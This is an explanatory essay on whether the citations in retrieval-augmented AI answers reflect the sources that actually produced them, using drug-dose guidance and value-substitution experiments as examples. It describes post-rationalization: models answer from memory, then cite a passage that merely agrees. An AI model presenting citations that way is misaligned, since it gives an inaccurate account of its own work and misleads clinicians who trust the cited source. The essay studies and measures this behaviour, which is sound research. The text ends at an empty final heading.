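# Do the sources an AI answer cites reflect what produced it? Citation faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation, with medical guidance as the test case

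## How a retrieval-augmented answer gets its citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to a language model's input before the model writes its answer. Developers use RAG because a language model on its own produces plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, and has no information newer than its training data. Most RAG products also print citations, which are numbers or links that tie a sentence to one of the fetched documents. Research on these citations is recent. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached, 96 of which appeared in 2024.

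Readers who see a number after a sentence usually assume that the sentence came from the cited document. Sometimes it did, but whether the number is any evidence of that depends on how the system attached it.

### From the question to the passages

OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool includes a sample request that a clinician might type about how semaglutide is used to treat diabetes. The sample code restricts the search to PubMed (an index of medical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the CDC and the FDA. It blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

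The search engine seldom receives the clinician's question as written. According to Google, its Gemini models first decide whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, write one or more queries. In Google's example, a question about who won Euro 2024 becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". OpenAI's tool also lets the model decide whether to search, so it can answer without searching. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, can refine a query after seeing the results, open a page, or look for a phrase inside it. Because the model writes the queries, what it learned about semaglutide in training influences the search before any document is retrieved.

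The search runs against an index, a lookup structure built beforehand by cutting documents into passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and began each chunk with the page title. For every question, they retrieved 30 chunks with BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A neural model called ColBERT v2 then reordered the 30, and the language model received the top five. A tutorial from Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, has the same stages in the same order, but its first search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

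The model receives only the five top-ranked passages. If the passage with this year's semaglutide recommendation ranks sixth, it is left out, and nothing in the answer will show that it was available.

The surviving passages go into the model's input as numbered blocks, along with the question and instructions. The model reads all of this as one long document and writes its answer a token at a time. The software then returns the answer with its citations, each linking a stretch of the answer to a source. The list of citations is usually shorter than the list of pages the model was given. OpenAI offers developers a separate field with every address the model consulted, and notes that these often outnumber the citations.

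### Memory and documents in the same answer

The model draws on two kinds of information to answer a question. Parametric memory is what it can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without a document. Retrieved context is the set of passages the software placed in the input for that question.

No ordinary RAG system draws only on the retrieved passages or only on the model's memory for a given sentence. The model computes each next token by running the entire input through its weights, which hold both remembered facts and the knowledge it needs to read the passages, such as English grammar, the fact that semaglutide is a drug, and the link between a brand name in the passage and the generic name in the question. The system has no setting that turns off the remembered facts and keeps the ability to read. A typical RAG system instructs the model to base its answer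 solely on the retrieved documents, as Schreieder and colleagues describe, but that instruction is just more text in the input, so it makes the model more likely to rely on the documents without forcing it to.

A claim's provenance is where it came from, which can be the model's memory, a particular passage, or both. It is both when, for example, a passage raises the odds of an answer that the model would probably have given anyway. The text of the answer doesn't show which of these applies. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that a model can produce identical wording whether it took the information from a document or from memory.

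### Three ways to attach a citation

Standard RAG gives a model retrieved documents to use in its answer, but it doesn't produce citations. Developers have to add a mechanism that links the answer to the documents, and they have three broad choices.

A system can have the model answer from memory alone, then search for documents that agree with what it wrote. Schreieder and colleagues found this design in 18% of the 126 works in their survey that use outside evidence, compared with 58% that retrieve before writing. A citation added afterwards can't reflect the origin of the answer, because the document was not in the input when the model wrote.

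The system can also retrieve passages first, let the model write an uncited answer with them in its context, and match sources to sentences afterward. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool that can do the matching. The tool takes a finished text and up to 200 reference passages, and returns the passages that support each sentence. Google notes that a person could have written the text. Because the tool doesn't use any record of how the text was produced, its citations can't show whether a model relied on those passages to write it.

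Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both of these designs unfaithful by design. That is slightly too strong for matching after retrieval. The passages were in the model's input, one of them may well have influenced the sentence, and the matcher may happen to pick that one. But the matcher picks a passage because it agrees with the sentence, so it could just as easily pick one that had no influence. The citation therefore shows that a passage supports the sentence, but not whether the model drew on it.

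The remaining choice is to have the model write the markers itself as it answers. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a current example. The software splits each document into sentences, the model outputs citations in a fixed format along with its answer, and the software converts them into exact quotations with their positions in the document. Because the same computation produces the claim and the marker, the marker could reflect where the claim came from. But nothing guarantees this, since the marker is also text that the model has learned to produce in suitable places. When van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on single-fact questions, they found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, and that this process can run alongside the answering. Their result shows that citing a source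 while writing can be separate from using it, but leaves open how often this happens in larger systems.

A developer who compares these designs on the usual measures may well choose one that can't show which sources produced an answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. Citing afterwards generally covered more of the sources that belonged in the answer. On one fact-checking dataset it reached 74% coverage against 27%, though with lower citation correctness (75% against 94%). Human judges also rated more of its answers fully supported, 78% against 69%. The paper therefore recommends citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes work, including healthcare. This is reasonable if the goal is to give the reader a supporting document, but none of the measures tested whether that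 document contributed to the answer.

### Command R+: the answer, then the cited answer

Some systems sit between these designs. Command R+ is a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from supplied documents, and Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+* prints the template that drives it. The template contains four instructions, which the model carries out in order:

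1. List the documents that are relevant to the question.
2. List the documents with facts that a good answer should cite.
3. Write "Answer:" and a full reply, with no citations in it.
4. Write "Grounded answer:" and a reply with symbols around each fact that comes from a document.

The card's worked example pairs a question about the biggest penguin in the world with two one-sentence documents. One describes the emperor penguin as the tallest, at up to 122 cm, and the other places it only in Antarctica. The model lists both documents twice, writes a two-sentence answer, and then repeats the answer word for word with citation markers added. The answer calls the emperor penguin the "tallest or biggest" penguin, but only "tallest" has a marker. This is correct because height is the only measure of size in either document. The word "biggest" came from the question or the model's memory, so even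 in a vendor's two-document demonstration, one sentence draws on more than the cited documents.

The model already has the whole uncited answer in its input when it writes the first citation marker, so adding citations is closer to annotating a text than composing one. This design still has an advantage over matching by a separate tool, because the same model writes the answer and adds the citations, and it selects documents before it starts the answer. Wallat and colleagues chose Command R+ for their experiment on unfaithful citation partly because they expected it to do better than systems that add citations from outside the model.

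Cohere's current developer guide, *RAG Citations*, covers the newer Command A+, and in its default mode the answer still comes first and the citations afterwards. The guide calls this mode "accurate", meaning that each citation is matched to the right stretch of text. An alternative "fast" mode inserts citations as the model writes, and the guide describes them as appearing at the exact moment the model uses a piece of outside context. The output shows when a citation appears, but it is an assumption that the model is using the passage at that moment, and the findings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give some reason to doubt it.

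### Correct, faithful and post-rationalized

Wallat and colleagues distinguish two properties of citations that earlier work often treated as one. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement it is attached to. It is faithful if it is correct and the document also causally influenced the model to produce the statement.

In their example, a model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 contains a sentence identifying Berlin as the capital of Germany, and Document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin", and its citation might come about in three ways.

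- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model produces "Berlin" from memory, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct and unfaithful.
- The model produces "Berlin" from memory and cites document 2, because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. The citation is simply wrong, since a remark about night-life doesn't support a claim about capitals.

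Post-rationalization occurs when a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that appears to agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe it as settling on the answer and then citing whichever passage looks near enough. Research teams use the term slightly differently, which affects what each one counts. Wallat and colleagues also apply it to the night-life citation, while Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, reserve it for citations that are correct but unfaithful.

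A reader can catch the night-life citation by opening document 2, but can't tell by reading whether the model used document 1 to write the answer or only cited it, because the answer would look the same either way.

Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a question about drug interactions, where the model recalls an answer from its training data and cites a document that happens to confirm it. A clinician who opens the document finds support for the answer and assumes the answer came from it. But the model may have picked the document because it agreed with the remembered answer. If that answer is out of date, an old document that agrees with it may look like a better match than a new one that doesn't.

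### The entailment check

The standard automatic test of a citation is an entailment check, which papers often call NLI, for natural language inference. A separate model judges whether the statement follows from the cited passage. Google Cloud's tool applies this principle strictly. Given two passages about the film *Titanic*, it finds no citation for the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", because Pitt did not star in it, although Winslet did.

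An entailment check measures correctness, meaning whether the source could support the claim. It doesn't test whether the source led the model to make the claim. As Abbas and colleagues observe, a citation chosen after the answer exists agrees with the answer because it was picked to match, so the check passes wherever the claim came from. To measure how well a score distinguishes between answers drawn from memory and answers drawn from the passages, researchers usually report its AUROC. This is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

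### What a clinician would need to know

Two questions remain open for the clinician with the semaglutide question: whether the split between the model's memory and the retrieved documents lets anyone audit where the answer came from, and how often the answer actually comes from the cited document. Researchers have studied the second mainly by altering the documents. In value substitution, they replace a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and check whether the answer changes to match. In a planting test, they copy words from the answer into an uncited passage and check whether the citation moves there.

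The guidance behind an answer may also be out of date. Medical bodies withdraw, narrow and replace their recommendations, but superseded guidance stays online, where a search can find it. The important date is the validity boundary, the day a recommendation stopped applying, but a citation normally shows at most the publication date.

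## Does separating memory from documents allow an audit of sources?

The hope that RAG would make answers traceable goes back to the paper that named it, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper described two problems with keeping all of a model's knowledge in its weights: people can't easily see why the model gave an answer, and they can't easily revise what it has learned. To address them, the paper proposed pairing a language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. Because the passages are ordinary text, people can read them, which makes the system partly interpretable, and edit them, which changes the knowledge available to it.

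Both claims are true of the index, but an audit requires something similar to be true of the answer, which also draws on the model's weights.

### Memory in the first RAG model

Current systems usually put all the retrieved passages into one input. Lewis and colleagues instead ran their language model, BART, separately on each retrieved document and combined the results:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

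The system calculates an answer's probability by summing over the retrieved documents. Each document contributes the probability that BART assigns to the answer given that document, weighted by the retriever's relevance score. In one version of the system, the sum is calculated separately for each token, so researchers can calculate which document has the most weight for each token.

The paper's own example shows a gap in this apparent record of provenance. The model had to write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five documents, one of which mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. As it wrote "Sun", the weight on the document with that title was high. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, as if the rest of the title no longer depended on any particular document. The researchers then gave BART the opening words "The Sun" without any documents,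 and it completed the title from memory. So a document probably prompted the title, and the model completed it from memory. The weights can't show how much came from memory, because they only compare documents with one another.

The model also answered some questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. Its accuracy on such questions was 11.8% in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy out passages would score zero. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the documents rather than from memory, but an auditor who searched the documents would not find the answers stated there.

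### Swapping the index

To show that the index could be updated, the team built one version from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates and asked the same model who held each one, using each index in turn.

With the 2016 index, the model named the 2016 leader 70% of the time. With the 2018 index, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. When the index and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leader with the 2018 index and 4% for the 2018 leader with the 2016 index.

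The weights and the questions stayed the same, so the index must have caused the difference. An organization that replaces its old documents can expect most of the affected answers to change, at least with a model as small as BART-large, which has 400 million parameters. Abbas and colleagues found that within one model family, reliance on memory generally rose with size.

The swap is much less informative about any single answer. For 12% of positions, or about ten, the model had the newer index and still named the old leader. The name may have come from the model's memory or from the 2018 Wikipedia, which also covers former leaders. The accuracy figure can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't explain another 20% or so of cases, in which the model named neither leader.

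If an answer changes after a swap, something in the index caused the change, but the researchers replaced millions of passages at once, so the result doesn't identify which passage was responsible. If the answer stays the same, the swap shows almost nothing about its source. The 82 questions were all about facts that had changed, but most statements about semaglutide are probably the same in last year's documents and this year's. A swap would leave those statements unchanged whether they came from the documents or from the model's memory.

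### A formal definition of a faithful citation

Auditing a single claim requires a more exact standard. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved for the question, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

They concede that the definition is abstract and that a single sufficient test for it is hard to devise. They instead offer two necessary conditions, which every faithful citation should meet but an unfaithful one might also meet.

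One condition is that if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one another way, such as from a different document or its memory. The other is that adding irrelevant documents shouldn't affect the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

Suppose someone edits the document about Germany's capital so that it names Bonn. A model that had relied on the document might now answer "Bonn", but it might also answer "Berlin" again from memory. Under the definition, its original citation would still have been faithful, yet an observer who sees only the answers couldn't distinguish this model from one that never used the document. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the condition about additions also has a weakness, because it assumes that the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

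Value substitution builds on the first condition, and the planting test builds on the second. Their results range from 1.2% of citable claims to 57% of citations, depending on the model and what the test counts.

### Four things an audit could deliver

"Where did this answer come from?" can be a request for any of the following:

- a record of the documents the model received
- proof that the cited document supports the claim
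- proof that the model used that document
- proof that the model used nothing else

RAG makes only the record easy to get, because the passages are already text in the model's input. The operator just has to save them, preferably as copies, since web pages change. The record is enough to check the first part of Wallat and colleagues' definition. It can also show that this year's guideline was missing from the input, but not that the guideline had no influence, because the model may have learned its contents in training.

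Proof of support takes a further step, in which a person or an entailment check compares the claim with the passage.

Proving that the model used a document requires an experiment, such as running the question again without that document. Developers could do this routinely with extra model runs, but a clinician looking at a finished answer can't.

The hardest thing to prove is that the model used only the documents. If deleting a document makes the answer disappear, the document was necessary, but memory may still have supplied part of the answer, as it probably did with the Hemingway titles. The evidence is strongest when a fact first appeared after the model's training data ended, because memory can't contain it. A correct and specific answer then almost certainly came from the documents.

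If an audit traces a claim to the model's memory, it can't go on to identify the document the claim came from. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) describes training datasets as "lost to citation". Some methods estimate which training items influenced an output, but they are approximate, require a lot of computation, and don't produce anything like a scholarly reference. A clinician who learned that a dose came from memory would have no source document or date to check.

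### When memory and a document hold the same fact

How much we can tell about an answer's origin depends on what the memory and the document each contain. In the table below, the fact is the current recommended dose of a drug, and the document either agrees with it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The entries don't account for lucky guesses.

| | Document agrees | Document contradicts | Document is silent |
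|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory knows the dose** | Correct answer: either source | Correct answer: memory. Document's dose: document | Correct answer: memory |
| **Memory doesn't know it** | Correct answer: document | Document's dose: document | Any answer is a guess |
| **Memory holds another dose** | Correct answer: document. Remembered dose: memory | Either source if the two wrong doses match; otherwise the answer shows which | Remembered dose: memory |

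A reader can identify the column by opening the document but can't identify the row, because the answer doesn't show what the model remembered. Even a reader who knew the row couldn't tell which store produced the answer in the top left cell, where both stores are right, or in the bottom middle cell when both hold the same superseded dose. In the second case, the answer is out of date but the citation is still correct, because the old document supports the old dose.

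Suppose the model has memorized the current dose and also receives a document that contains it. Removing the document wouldn't change the answer, and neither would erasing the memory, if that were possible, because either source is enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it means that removing one source at a time can't show what caused the answer.

The same problem arises within documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that repeat their facts, for example in both a chart and the text. They covered the passage that human annotators had marked as the source and asked four models the question again. When the input held another copy of the fact, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, 20% to 53% stayed correct, in some cases because the value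 was still visible in a figure or logo. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the drop was large for all four.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that often get confused in such tests. Covering one passage tests whether the answer depends on that passage. Covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the input. The third question is which copy the model used, and neither test shows this. By analogy, a fact in the model's memory is another copy, but one that nobody can cover. Even covering every copy in the input can therefore fail as a test for such facts, because the model may still produce the answer from memory.

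Yuan and colleagues also tried dividing the credit among text blocks with ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of blocks and estimates how much each one contributes. When a fact had copies, the marked block received about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single block normally would. This may describe shared influence fairly, but it doesn't identify the copy the model read.

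The model may have copied the dose from the document with no contribution from its memory, or the other way round. Van Dort and Heuss argue that only an examination of the model's internals can settle such cases. But it's also possible that both sources made the same words more likely and that either would have been enough, in which case there is no single cause to find.

This shows that the formal definition is ambiguous. If "causally affected" means that the statement would have been different without the document, no citation for a fact the model firmly remembers can be faithful. If it means only that the document made the statement somewhat more likely, nearly every relevant passage qualifies. When a fact is in both the model's memory and the documents, an audit may be able to report only that both were available.

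### The case that support is enough

One can reasonably argue that readers don't need to know any of this, and an influential definition of attribution leaves origin out. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) treat a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would accept "According to the source, [statement]". One of their examples is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date passes the test, because the reader can work out his age. How the system arrived at 25 doesn't matter. The quality of the source doesn't either, and Rashkin and colleagues leave it to other measures.

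*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, regardless of which model produced it. A contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the output, and it holds only for a particular model.

They define a source's contribution counterfactually, as how the output would differ if the model had trained without that source. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A source contributed if removing it changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing. In an appendix, they extend the definition to retrieved documents by considering what the model would have written without the document in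 its input.

In discussing medicine, Worledge and colleagues classify the citations that clinicians see as corroborative. They present contributive attribution mainly as a tool for developers, who could use it to find the training data behind a wrong answer. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) similarly treats citations as a tool for users, which should therefore be easy to check.

Human practice supports this position. A doctor who remembers a dose, looks up the guideline and cites it in a letter has done nothing wrong, even though the dose came from memory. Similarly, if a clinician checks an AI answer by opening the semaglutide guideline, confirming that it is current and applies to the patient, and finding the recommendation there, it makes no difference to the patient whether the model got the recommendation from a retrieved document or from its training.

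### When origin matters

That defense depends on the reader checking the documents, and some are hard to check. Wallat and colleagues note that in medicine and law, deciding whether a long document supports a claim can require understanding it in detail. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to flag sources that required expert knowledge, then left the flagged items out of the scores. Many clinical guidelines would presumably be flagged. Readers also seem to trust citations without checking them. Silvello cites earlier work finding that users over-trust answers with citations even when the citations are random.

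A reader who doesn't check the cited guideline takes the citation as a sign that the answer follows it, and post-rationalization makes that sign misleading. Knowing whether the answer came from memory or the document would only partly fix this, because a model can use a document and still misread it.

The origin of a claim also matters when a reader treats agreement as independent confirmation. A current guideline that contains the dose is good evidence for the dose, however the model arrived at it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim it didn't produce. But the origin does affect how much the agreement between the model and the guideline adds. If the model copied the dose from the guideline, or learned it from that same guideline in training, the reader has one source. If the model learned the dose elsewhere,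 the reader may have two.

Agreement between an answer and its cited source is even weaker evidence that the source produced the answer when the model can choose which source to cite. If the search returns both an old guideline and a new one, a model can answer from memory and cite whichever guideline matches, so the answer and the citation will agree whether its memory is outdated or current.

The strongest reason to care where an answer comes from is that memory goes out of date. A hospital pharmacist who replaces an old guideline in the index is relying on Lewis and colleagues' claim that editing the documents updates the system. The replacement works for answers that come from the documents, but an answer from memory may stay the same, and the pharmacist has no direct way to correct it.

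## Experiments that alter a fact in the documents

Value substitution gets around the problem of a fact held in both the model's memory and the documents by making the two sources disagree.

### One question, asked twice

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on questions such as when Apple made the first iPhone. It has five steps:

1. The model receives the question with five retrieved passages and answers that the iPhone came out in 2007.
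2. Software finds a number that occurs in both the answer and the passages, in this case 2007.
3. The software replaces that number throughout the passages with a false one, 1967.
4. The model receives the same question with the edited passages and writes a new answer.
5. If the new answer contains 1967, the software labels the claim as coming from the documents. If it contains 2007, the label is memory. If it contains neither year, the claim stays undecided.

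Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote that Apple released the iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages it was given. It can hardly have learned that date in training, so the date came from the edited text. The same model correctly answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, again citing two passages. The software had replaced 1037 with 1866 in the passages, so the model presumably learned the correct year in training.

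### Earlier versions of the test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed the method with names as well as numbers. One of their passages reported that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed Germany to Taiwan and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and the model still answered Germany. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted the new answers into original, substitute and other. Their main measure leaves out the "other" answers:

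memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. When the replacement was a different type of fact, such as an organization in place of a year, models kept the original answer more often if it was a date or number than if it was a name.

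How the models were trained explains much of this. Longpre and colleagues had trained theirs on a single retrieved passage per question, which did not always contain the answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) trained a reader on several passages at once, and its ratio stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another. Adding altered passages to the training data also lowered the ratio, from 27.1% to 1.9% in one of Longpre and colleagues' comparisons.

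Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, applied the idea to 1,294 questions on six subjects. For 249 of them, the answer was a drug dose from UpToDate, a reference site that many clinicians use. The researchers multiplied each dose by factors between 0.1 and 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The answer in the source was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. With a document, it answered as follows:

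| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its own mistake when the document was right, but it also accepted a dose 50% higher than the real maximum. It rejected doses that were further off. Across the dataset, models were less likely to adopt a document's value when it was further from their own answer, and when they had given that answer with high probability. So the false value an experimenter chooses partly determines how many answers appear to come from memory.

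Models also differed widely. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both models are now more than two years old.

### How often the old value came back

None of that work tested whether an answer from memory carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues did, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. They gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that take a few sentences to answer. The rates below are shares of the decided claims, calculated the same way as Longpre and colleagues' ratio.

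| Model | Claims from memory | Rate (95% interval) | Memory claims with a citation | Document claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 89% | 93% |
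| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, but most of the evidence for this comes from the smallest and largest models. The 3B and 7B models have about the same rate, and the intervals for 3B, 7B and 14B overlap. The rate differs at least as much between families as it does between sizes. Llama-3.1-8B has almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size.

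Larger models probably rely on memory more because they have memorized more. When Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, it produced the original value in 220 cases. After the edit, 13% of those claims came from memory, compared with 3% of the claims whose value it had not produced. But it still gave the false value from the passages in 191 of the 220 cases.

The four models larger than 1.5B parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the documents. A reader therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether these models had used the passages.

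However, anyone who opened these particular citations would notice the mismatch, because the model cited passages containing 1866 for a statement about 1037. In ordinary use the passages would contain 1037 and support the statement, so the reader would have no reason for suspicion. The experiment is meant to provide evidence about that ordinary case, but the evidence is indirect.

Abbas and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, one of long explanations and one of questions whose answers are lists. The rates were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they come from only four and three claims.

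### Moving the date further

In the main experiment, the software moved years by 18 to 40. Abbas and colleagues repeated it on two models with smaller and larger shifts:

| Shift in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For the 7B model, the largest shift produced more than three times as many memory claims as the smallest. A model that does not place a television series in the wrong century may still have processed the passage and rejected its date as wrong, as we would want. Abbas and colleagues accept this and suggest that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They regard the smallest shift as the closest approximation to provenance. That makes 4.6% and 8.5% better estimates than the headline range of 1.2% to 15.7%, but they cover only two of the six models.

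Some edits in the main experiment were larger than intended. The software treats a number as a year only if it lies between 1600 and 2029, and multiplies any other number, which is presumably why an edit moved the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. This and two other number-handling faults affected 25 of the 7B model's decided claims. Excluding those claims changes the model's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

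The prompt had a bigger effect. Abbas and colleagues normally showed the model two sample answers with citations before the question. With the same model and documents, the 7B model's rate was 5.4% with no samples and 12.6% with four. They suggest that samples teach the model to cite, which gives it more cited claims to get wrong. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

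### The error in the titles

The first version of the experiment had a serious fault, because the software edited the body of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 throughout its text. If a model answered 2016, the software labelled the answer as coming from memory, even though the model could have read it in the title.

Human checkers disagreed with the software on 18 of 97 claims, 15 of them because the software had left titles unedited. The researchers then found that 31% to 95% of the supposed memory claims, depending on the condition, still had the true value in a title or in the question. They changed the software to edit titles as well, and dropped any case where the question contained the value.

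| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lists | 16.2% | 2.4% |

Abbas and colleagues describe the error as roughly doubling the rates, though it multiplied them by anything from less than 1.5 to nearly 7. The error also made the uncorrected figures very similar across models and datasets, which was why they had looked convincing.

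The correction removes copies of the number but not every clue to it. A passage that places the iPhone's release in 1967 might still mention a later iPhone from 2008, and a language model could infer that 1967 is wrong. The software would then attribute the answer to the model's memory, even though the passage had helped produce it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the corrected data.

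### Answers that question the passage

Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the altered fact while flagging it as a possible error, which the test had not allowed for. For example, when the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model output December 20, 2029, with a note that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error in the information it had received.

Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as flagging a conflict if it contained both the true and the false value and also objected to the source. Qwen2.5-14B did this in 140 of its records (25.7%), Llama-3.1-8B in five, Qwen2.5-7B in one, and the smaller models in none. The phrases that counted as objections came from the 14B model's answers, so the search may have missed objections that other models worded differently. But the gap also appears without those phrases, since 58% of the 14B model's initially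 undecided answers contained both values, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The 14B model raised 43 of these flags even when dates were shifted by only two to five years, so the flags don't depend on absurd dates. It raised 193 with the largest shifts.

The main results count these answers as coming from the documents because they state the false value. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. An answer that gives one date, and another as a reason to doubt it, draws on both sources, so neither figure describes these answers well. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than a citation alone because it shows where the sources differ.

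The same answers accounted for most of the disagreements between the software and human judges in a second round of checks. Three graduate students each judged 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the software's labels. Their majority verdict matched the software 82.8% of the time, slightly more often than the students matched one another (74.8% to 81.4%). In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the software attributed the answer to the documents and the students attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had repeated the passage while objecting to it. If the students were right, the test undercounts answers that come from memory. Abbas and colleagues think instead that people tend to read an obviously false answer as the model's own error, even when it faithfully repeats the passage.

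Automated graders can make a similar mistake. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, the grader, marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice, although the answer agreed with both the passage and the expected response. Abbas and colleagues' software avoids this bias because it only looks for numbers in the text.

### What a forced conflict leaves open

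The test shows what a model does when its memory and the documents disagree. Retrieved passages usually agree with the model's memory, at least on well-known facts, and the model may behave differently when they do.

The test could mislead in either direction. A model might take 2007 from an ordinary passage, then reject an edited passage that says 1967 because that date is absurd. The test would attribute the original answer to memory, although it came from the document. Or a model might answer 2007 from memory when the passages agree, and follow the passages only when they conflict with its memory. The test would then attribute the original answer to the document, although it came from memory. The measured rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often ordinary answers come from memory.

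The label also covers only the number the software changed. One question asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The software changed the film's year to 1952 in the passages, but the model mentioned "1977" in passing, so the claim counted as coming from memory. The answer to the question, Jerry Reed, may well have come from the passages.

The test works only for claims that contain a shared number. About 70% of ASQA answers had one, but only 16.5% of the long explanations and 21.8% of the lists did. In medicine, the method could test a dose or an age threshold, but not a statement that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, unless researchers changed the meaning of the sentence instead of a number.

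Between 19% and 24% of records were also undecided, including about 125 of 545 for Qwen2.5-14B. If all of those came from memory, the model's overall rate would be about 33%, and if none did, it would be about 10%. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the uncertainty is larger than the printed interval of 10.4% to 16.9%.

Abbas and colleagues tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters because they also wanted to compare ways of detecting memory claims, which required token probabilities that the largest commercial models don't provide. The substitution test requires only the models' answers, so others have run versions of it on bigger models.

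### Larger models

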